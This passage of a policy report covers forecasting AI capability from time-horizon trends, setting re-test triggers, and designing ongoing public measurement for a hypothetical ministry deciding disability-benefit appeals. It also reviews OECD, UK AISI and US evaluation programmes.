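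The company figures are much lower. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Starting from these figures, the same doubling times lead to very different dates.

| Starting point | 80% horizon | Eight hours at 4 months per doubling | Eight hours at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
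| METR's software tasks, May 2026 | 3 h 6 min | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| OpenAI's research work, October 2026 | 16 min | June 2028 | August 2029 |
| Google's research work, about September 2026 | 9 min | August 2028 | February 2030 |

Naam also argues that real-work horizons are growing more slowly than METR's, which would push these dates back further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster improvement on longer tasks. From March to October, agents' estimated success without help rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. If the log-odds kept rising at that pace, agents would reach 80% on the longer tasks around September 2027.

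That date comes from extending a line through two data points, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned what to give the agents. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the overall date is a poor guide to either type of work.

### How earlier projections turned out

Projections of benchmark results have more often been too low than too high. AISI first estimated that models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks doubled every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the revised trend. When Ho and colleagues fitted their trend line only to models released before September 2024, it slightly underestimated the following year's results. They chose that date to make the test hard, because the first reasoning models appeared just afterwards and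 the earlier data contained no sign of them.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' benchmark scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, with more mixed results. They used release dates to predict a general ability rating, and that rating to predict the scores. They expected the best agents to score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026, and agents with little elicitation to score 54%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the same model scored over 70% with a deliberately simple scaffold. The forecast was therefore much too low for the simple agents. It appears somewhat too high for the best agents, but that gap may be due to faulty tests that OpenAI later found, which could have limited even a perfect model to 84%.

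People who work closely with these systems have also underestimated them. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because it was using AI in its research.

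At least one prominent forecast about real work has been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, projected that by about now models would complete tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the tasks they can manage in research inside AI companies. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scenario described benchmark-style tasks in a fast-moving future and said that real work could lag behind. It is still a good warning to the ministry not to read a correct benchmark forecast as a forecast about casework.

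### Slowdowns and breaks in the trend

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same. *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' spending on computation. From then on, spending on reinforcement learning cannot grow much faster than the total computation budget. Ho and colleagues note that their extrapolation could also fail if growth in training compute slows.

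In the constructed example, a slowdown matters most if appeals are much harder for models than software is. If the doubling time lengthened to 14 months and the horizon for appeals were a tenth of the horizon for software, models would reach eight-hour appeals in late October 2031, around the end of the staffing plan. If the two horizons were equal, the same slowdown would delay the date only to December 2027.

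Progress could also speed up further. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in either conclusion. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

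Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who find that increased spending explains much of the acceleration. A change at one company may not affect the overall frontier. The public ECI frontier rose by 14 to 15 points a year on both of Epoch AI's estimates, with no sign of a doubling.

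Ho and colleagues look for such breaks by fitting two straight lines to the frontier models' capability scores. They estimate the date at which the lines meet from the data, then divide the later slope by the earlier one, and count a ratio above two as an acceleration. In simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months. In the historical data, it put the break at April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is 1.95, so the best-known acceleration in the record falls just short of their threshold.

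The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on noise and record length. Suppose speed doubles in one period out of five and the method always detects it. Out of 100 periods, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to decide what to investigate. For the ministry, an alarm would justify an early test, which is cheap, but not a new staffing plan.

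### What should trigger a new test

A projected date can be years too early or too late, so the ministry also needs re-test triggers, which are events or dates, fixed in advance, that require it to test again. In the constructed example, a full test of 60 appeals costs $6,000 for marking and up to $4,800 for tokens.

| Trigger | What it misses | What it costs the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar: every six months | A much better release the week after a test | Up to $21,600 a year, even if nothing has changed |
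| Training compute: four times that of the last model tested | Better scaffolds, longer reasoning, and compute figures that developers keep secret | Little to monitor, if the figures are public |
| Release: each new leader on the ECI | New scaffolds, price cuts, and changes to a hosted model that keeps its name | About $80,000 a year at one new leader every seven weeks |
| Score near a threshold | A jump from far below the threshold to above it | Almost nothing, if the scores already exist |
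| Incident: someone shows that a model can do the work | Successes that nobody reports | Nothing until it happens, then an urgent test and possibly the cost of past mistakes |

A public score is a poor threshold on its own, because the organisation that publishes it may be slow or may skip a model. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and doesn't promise to cover every notable release. In the summer of 2026, it still had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

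Until 2026, Anthropic used both compute and time to decide when a model needed a full assessment. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required one if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model fully assessed, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as extra computation, so a method that halves the computation needed doubles the effective compute.

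Ho and colleagues estimate that a fourfold step raised capability by about 0.23 units in the model families they studied, which corresponds to 1.2 doublings of the time horizon. A model could therefore go from a three-hour horizon to nearly eight hours with slightly more than one such step. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold each year. At that rate, effective compute would quadruple in about nine months even with no increase in actual computation, so the six-month rule would apply first. Both figures are rough, because their estimates of the yearly reduction range from none to fiftyfold.

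In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with one based on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one of the thresholds the company now uses, which is met when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's August report said its models had not reached that threshold. METR estimated a speed-up of about two for October, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, and thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, as thinking that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. If she is right, the August finding was out of date in less than three months, and with six months between reviews, Anthropic might not have detected the change until the following February.

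The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, bases the timing of reassessments on both events and time elapsed. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds, for example after further training, access to new tools, more computation at the time of use, or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. During development, signatories should run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, which may be based on time, training compute or the tools a model can use.

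A trigger works only if it removes the choice of whether to test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, and some companies had weakened commitments between versions without explanation. A ministry that promises to test again "when appropriate" will probably not do so in a busy year.

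### Setting the date

In the constructed example, the ministry can keep costs down by giving each new ECI leader a short screening test before deciding on a full one. Screening a model on 20 appeals with one marker would cost at most $2,600, or about $19,000 a year at the present rate of releases. Suppose the ministry runs a full test whenever a model gets at least eight of the 20 right. A model with a true success rate of 15% would reach eight only about once in 170 screenings, and a model with a true rate of 80% would almost never score below eight.

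Screening won't catch everything, so the ministry should also set a date for the next full test. It should base that date on a fast case rather than the most likely one, because an unnecessary test costs about $11,000 and a missed change could lead to years of hiring for the wrong jobs. Suppose the whole frontier is moving twice as fast as the four-month trend, and Model A's true success rate in September was 26%, the top of its interval. The best models would then reach an 80% success rate after 4.1 doublings of two months each, in May 2027.

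Testing in March leaves two months to mark the drafts and revise the plan. The ministry can then write the expiry date into the finding: "Tested September 2026. Do not rely on this after 31 March 2027. Test sooner if a new model passes screening, a supplier offers a better scaffold, or the price of tokens halves."

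## Setting up an institution that keeps measuring

The ministry's finding on Model A expires on 31 March 2027. By then the official who wrote it may have changed jobs, and nobody may remember where the 60 appeals are or which budget paid for marking them. A one-off assessment leaves nobody responsible for replacing the finding when it expires, so the expiry date is of little use.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should invest in permanent ways of measuring what AI systems can do and how they affect society, because ordinary governance struggles to keep pace with AI. A government that did this could notice dangerous capabilities early and steer AI towards useful work. They suggested starting with pilot projects. Several public bodies now do part of what they proposed.

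### Four public programmes

The OECD publishes AI Capability Indicators, and the UK's testing body, the AI Security Institute, has published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research for governments. The United States has a testing centre that began at NIST, the federal standards agency.

| Programme | What it covers | How often | Access to models | What it publishes |
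|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | Nine human abilities, each on five levels | Ratings from November 2024, with an update planned for early 2026 | None needed | A level for each ability, with reasons |
| AISI | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards, effects on society | Continuous testing, one trends report, posts on single models | Sometimes before release, by voluntary agreement | Combined trends, without details of dangerous tasks |
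| International AI Safety Report | Published research on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Yearly, with two Key Updates in late 2025 | None needed | A full review without policy recommendations |
| US centre | Selected American and foreign models | No fixed schedule | Voluntary agreements, plus weights that anyone can download | Reports on particular models |

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years. In late 2024, 25 researchers reviewed the result. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in the area it measures. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 in social interaction,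 problem solving, critical thinking (including awareness of one's own thinking), handling objects, and robotics.

These levels describe the best AI system of any kind, so they can mislead someone who wants to know about language models. Creativity gets a 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while typical language models get a 2. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the 2 for problem solving reflects older rule-based programs, and language models get only a 1. An official in the hypothetical ministry who took the problem-solving score of 2 as applying to chatbots would overrate the chatbots of 2024.

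The rule for awarding a level is also unclear. One chapter requires *most* aspects of the level, while the other says that AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. The difference matters for language, where the experts placed the best models on the border between levels 2 and 3. The models did most of what level 3 describes but reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn as they went. The experts gave them a 3 under the looser wording and might well have kept them at 2 under the stricter one.

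AISI runs its own tests, and between November 2023 and late 2025 it tested more than 30 frontier systems, usually with ten attempts at each task. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The trends report doesn't say which model got which result, so it shows how fast the frontier is moving but not what a particular model can't do. AISI's shorter posts supply some of the missing names. In spring 2026, for example, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

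The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also explains why its figures may be too low. It often can't fine-tune a model, doesn't give it as much inference compute as possible, and doesn't always build a special scaffold for it. The report dates each result by the model's first release, even where AISI tested a later version, which can make older models look better than they were at release and progress look slower.

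The International AI Safety Report involves no testing. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, describes the second edition, from February 2026, as the work of independent experts with input from over 100 specialists. The first edition came out in January 2025 and needed updating within the year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models were new and their effects uncertain when the first edition appeared, and that millions of people were soon using them daily. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to about 25%. They therefore published a first Key Update in October 2025. The *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November, but it covered safeguards and risk management, so readers interested in capabilities had to wait for the full report in February.

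The American centre opened as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. In September 2025 it published a report comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. The report named the models, so it is closer to what the ministry needs than AISI's trends report, but none of its tests resembled a benefit appeal.

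### What slow publication costs

The OECD's ratings, published on 3 June 2025, describe AI as of November 2024. OpenAI had released o3, a much stronger reasoning model, in April 2025. The OECD left o3 to the next edition, so the ratings were already behind the most capable models when they were published.

Two numbers determine how old a published result gets. One is the delay between testing and publication, and the other is the time between editions:

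age when replaced = delay + time between editions

average age while in use = delay + half the time between editions

If the OECD had published every 12 months, readers would have relied on the first ratings until they were 19 months old. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), the frontier would have moved about 24 points in that time, roughly the gap between GPT-4 (about 126) and GPT-5 (150).

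| Schedule | Delay (months) | Between editions (months) | Average age (months) | Age when replaced (months) | Rise of the frontier by then (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, if yearly | 7 | 12 | 13 | 19 | 23.8 |
| The same, published faster | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 17.5 |
| The ministry's test, twice a year | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10.0 |
| A monthly survey of experts | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

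Cutting the delay before publication by a month lowers the average age of the results by a month, while cutting the time between editions by a month lowers it by only half a month. Faster publication also needs no extra testing. The OECD could have published nine numbers, with a sentence on each, as soon as its reviewers were satisfied, and the long explanation later. This would have given less protection against misreading, which matters because these levels are easy to misread.

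The actual schedule has been slower than yearly. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. In June 2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed a new measure based on the indicators but no new ratings. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still called the indicators a beta version and listed keeping them up to date as a priority for 2026. If the November 2024 ratings are still in use two years later, the frontier will have moved about 30 points since the experts made them.

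The OECD's levels are very broad, so they go out of date more slowly than narrow ones, and a model could gain 24 points on the ECI without reaching the next level. But the experts' main reasons for not rating language models higher were weak reasoning and invented facts, and developers improved reasoning most in the following year. The ratings most likely to have changed are the ones an employer of office workers would look at first.

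Newer publications can also contain old ratings. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, from May 2026, compares the abilities each occupation needs with AI's abilities as rated by the indicators, to assess effects on work over the next five to ten years. If it uses the November 2024 ratings, the AI it describes as "current" was 18 months out of date on publication. The paper finds that AI is closest to having the abilities needed for routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from those needed for work that requires contextual judgement and responsibility. A caseworker deciding an appeal does both kinds of work, so the ministry could conclude from the result that AI is close to being able to do that job or far from it.

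### Choices in designing a programme

Experts can rate abilities that have no good test. The OECD's experts could comment on social interaction and creativity, which a body that relied on benchmarks would have had to leave out or measure with a poor substitute. Human abilities also change slowly, so the OECD expects its scales to stay useful until AI passes the top level, long after most benchmarks have saturated. But expert ratings still have the weaknesses of the OECD's adult-skills survey.

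The OECD plans to combine the two methods. It intended to start a monthly expert survey in 2026, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and to begin developing tests in 2027 for levels that lack them. That seems sensible for a body that covers capabilities from language to robotics. The ministry has one narrow task and thousands of closed files, so it should test directly and use its experts to mark the drafts.

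A public body also owes people reasons for its decisions, which makes secret test items hard to justify. If the ministry stops recruiting because of a test that no union representative may see, staff will reasonably distrust the result. But publishing the appeals would make claimants' medical histories public, and developers may train on them. The ministry can publish the marking guide and let a few outsiders inspect the current files under a duty of confidence. It can also release invented appeals of similar difficulty to show what the test looks like.

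Security is also a reason to withhold some results. A detailed public account of which models best help someone make a virus would be useful to people who want to cause harm. But until December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had mainly shared its findings inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, so schools and employers had to plan for two years with little of the evidence their government was collecting.

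The trends report shows that a testing body can publish a finding without publishing the test. In it, people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A policymaker can use that number, and the report reveals nothing about the protocol. But outsiders can't check whether the task was fair, so someone with security clearance who doesn't work for AISI should check it for them.

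Early access to models can eliminate the publication delay, since testers can have their results ready on release day. It also lets a developer fix problems before release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI and the companies using AISI's findings in this way to strengthen safeguards. However, the version AISI receives may have different safeguards from the public one, so pre-release results need to be checked again after release. The factsheet mentions testing both before and after deployment.

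The harder problem is that a testing body has a reason to word its report on one model gently if it relies on the company's goodwill for early access to the next. There is no evidence here that AISI has done so, and its posts on single models include plenty of findings that a developer would not welcome. The ministry can avoid the incentive to soften its reports by buying access like any other customer. It will run the public version of whatever model it chooses, so early access would gain it a few weeks at most.

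Shared international work is attractive to countries with no frontier developer. In a February 2026 post on the AISI website, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes what its members agree on and what remains open. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain planned to use a July meeting of AI security institutes to publish best practice on evaluating models. In October, The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* described a renewed agreement under which the two governments will exchange evaluation methods and explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges.

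Countries that share methods can compare results and avoid paying twice for the same tests, but reaching agreement can be slow. The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel gives the report weight with governments that would ignore a British report, but getting its comments every month would be hard. A national team can publish within days, but if every country has one, each must negotiate its own access to models, and small countries have little to bargain with.

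It makes sense for countries to share general tests of hacking or biology, because the question is the same everywhere and specialists are scarce. Benefit law differs between countries, and no international body will test models on it. The ministry should use other organisations' evidence on hacking and biology, and pay for its own tests on benefit law.

### Measurement without authority

AISI can't stop the release of a model in which it finds a problem. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* points out that, unlike a regulator, the institute does not approve or ban models. Its findings inform ministers, security agencies and companies, none of whom has to act on them.

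AISI can't insist on seeing a model either. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI wrote that month that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to a model called Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

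Accounts of what happened in between differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies abroad. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* is more cautious and notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On either account, AISI could have had excellent tests but no models to run them on.

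Later in October, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million for AISI. The money will pay for more testing, but it doesn't give AISI a right to access the models. Only a law in a country where the developers operate, or a condition of selling in Britain, could do that.

The American centre should have less trouble with access, since most frontier developers are in the same country. Its influence over what happens next is harder to judge. In *AI #190*, an October 2026 newsletter, Zvi lists "CAISSI to White House" among the week's regulatory news. A centre inside the White House would be closer to the people who make decisions, but would find it harder to publish results that embarrassed them. That is the usual argument for keeping technical measurement in a standards agency.

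Testers can have some authority without the power to ban anything. It may be enough to require someone else to answer them. In the constructed example, the head of staffing could be required to publish a written reply to each test result within 30 days, explaining any decision not to change the recruitment plan.

### Rules that refer to a series

Many governments raise pensions in line with a price index. The law names the index, the statistical office keeps it current, and parliament doesn't have to vote each time prices change. A policy on AI can refer to a maintained measure in the same way, instead of relying on what models could do when the policy was written. In the constructed example, the ministry could rewrite four of its sentences this way.

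| Written for one moment | Written for a series |
|---|---|
| Language models cannot draft appeal decisions. | In September 2026 Model A, in the attached configuration, drafted correct decisions on fewer than 80% of appeals. Do not rely on this after 31 March 2027. |
| A caseworker must draft every decision. | A caseworker drafts every decision until a model has met the standard in two consecutive tests on new appeals. |
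| The ministry will recruit 30 caseworkers by 2031. | The ministry will recruit six caseworkers in 2027 and decide each later year's number after that year's March test. |
| Staff may use the approved drafting tool. | Approval ends when the supplier changes the underlying model and resumes when the new version passes a screening test. |

Someone has to decide what happens when a finding expires and nobody has replaced it. When a finding of inability expires, the ministry no longer knows whether models can do the work. The rule that a caseworker drafts every decision should therefore stay in force after the expiry date, while permission to rely on a model should lapse.

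The second row requires two passes because a model can pass once by luck. To meet the 80% standard, a model must get at least 48 of 60 appeals right. The probabilities below assume that the appeals are independent and the second test uses new ones.

| True success rate | Passes one test | Passes two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 58% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% |

A model that succeeds 70% of the time would pass a single test about once in 18 tries, and the ministry will test many models. Requiring a second pass makes such false passes rare and hardly affects a model that is right 90% of the time, though it delays a good model by a couple of months and costs about $10,800 more. Whether a model near the standard passes will still depend on chance whatever the ministry does, which is a good reason not to attach drastic consequences to the exact figure of 80%.

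Lawyers and employers have a serious objection, which is that people need to know what a rule will require of them next year, and they can't if the rule refers to a measure that keeps changing. The measure may also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as when METR revised its tasks and GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. If a law had placed extra duties on any model with a horizon of three hours or more, that revision would have brought GPT-5 under it overnight, and whoever maintains the measure would in effect have been making law.

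Careful drafting can deal with much of this. The law can name the edition of the measure and require the maintainer to publish the old and new editions side by side for a year before switching. It can give people notice, so that a threshold crossed in March takes effect in September. It can let technicians replace worn-out test items but leave the threshold to the minister or parliament. People then know the procedure in advance, though not the result.

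A fixed rule can also change suddenly. If the rule is that a caseworker must draft every decision, a minister under pressure to save money may change it within a week once a model can plainly do the job. With a published series of scores, staff would have seen the scores climb for a year or two before that. But scores may not always climb gradually, for the reasons given earlier, so the series can't guarantee a warning.

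The objection is right about one class of rules. A claimant's right to have a named person answer for the decision, and to appeal against it, doesn't depend on how well models write, so those rights should stay fixed however high the scores go. The ministry should use the updated measurements for staffing, purchasing and test schedules, where relying on old results is expensive and a change can be reversed.

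### The ministry's monitoring plan

In the constructed example, the whole plan fits on a page.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Can any available model draft decisions on eight-hour disability-benefit appeals to the ministry's standard, and how much time can a model save a caseworker? |
| Owner | A named official and a deputy in the appeals office, neither of whom buys AI tools or manages recruitment |
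| Standard | Two experienced caseworkers, who do not know who wrote the draft, accept the outcome and reasons in at least 80% of appeals |
| Screening | Every new leader on the ECI attempts 20 appeals, and eight or more correct drafts lead to a full test |
| Full test | Every March and September, on 60 newly closed appeals, with up to 100 million tokens per appeal |
| Time trial | Every February, the ministry assigns live appeals at random to caseworkers with and without the best available model |
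| Link between years | Every September, one stored open-weight model attempts 20 of the new appeals |
| Early test | A supplier offers a better scaffold, the price of tokens halves, or someone reports a credible success |
| Access | Ordinary public releases at the normal price, on terms that forbid training on the files |
| Publication | Within two months: models, dates, configuration, scores, cost and marking guide, but no claimants' files |
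| Response | The head of staffing replies in writing within 30 days |
| Outside check | Once a year, someone from another ministry re-marks a sample of accepted and rejected drafts |

The full tests and screening cost roughly $43,000 a year, including $2,600 for the linking model but not the owner's salary. The time trial adds little to this cost because it uses live appeals.

Suppose the ministry decides 12,000 such appeals a year. If each appeal takes eight hours and a caseworker works 1,600 hours a year, it needs 60 caseworkers. If the February trial shows that a model cuts the time to three hours, the ministry needs 23.

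About six caseworkers leave each year, so the ministry normally hires six. At $50 an hour, six caseworkers it didn't need would cost $480,000 a year, about eleven times the testing budget. If it wrongly hired none, 1,200 people a year would wait for decisions that nobody had time to make. The ministry can decide in advance how each test result will affect hiring.

| Result by March | Hiring that year | Next step |
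|---|---|---|
| No model passes, and the trial shows little time saved | Six permanent caseworkers | Carry on testing |
| No model passes, but appeals take three hours with a model's help | None | Introduce the tool and retrain staff for other work |
| One model passes once | Six caseworkers on one-year contracts | Test it again on new appeals within two months |
| One model passes twice | None | Let it draft live appeals, with a caseworker checking and signing each decision |
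| A model already in use fails after an update | Six caseworkers on one-year contracts | Go back to the earlier version or to drafting by hand |

If the ministry stopped hiring and a tenth of its caseworkers left each year, it would still have 54 after one year and 35 after five. At that pace, a ministry that misread one March result would have lost only six people by the next. Dismissing 37 caseworkers at once would save more money if the result held up, but the ministry would lose the people who mark the tests and know how to decide an appeal when the model is wrong.

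When the March test is late, the September finding still expires on 31 March, and the owner tells the minister that the ministry does not currently know whether a model can do the work. Until the test is finished, the ministry hires on one-year contracts.
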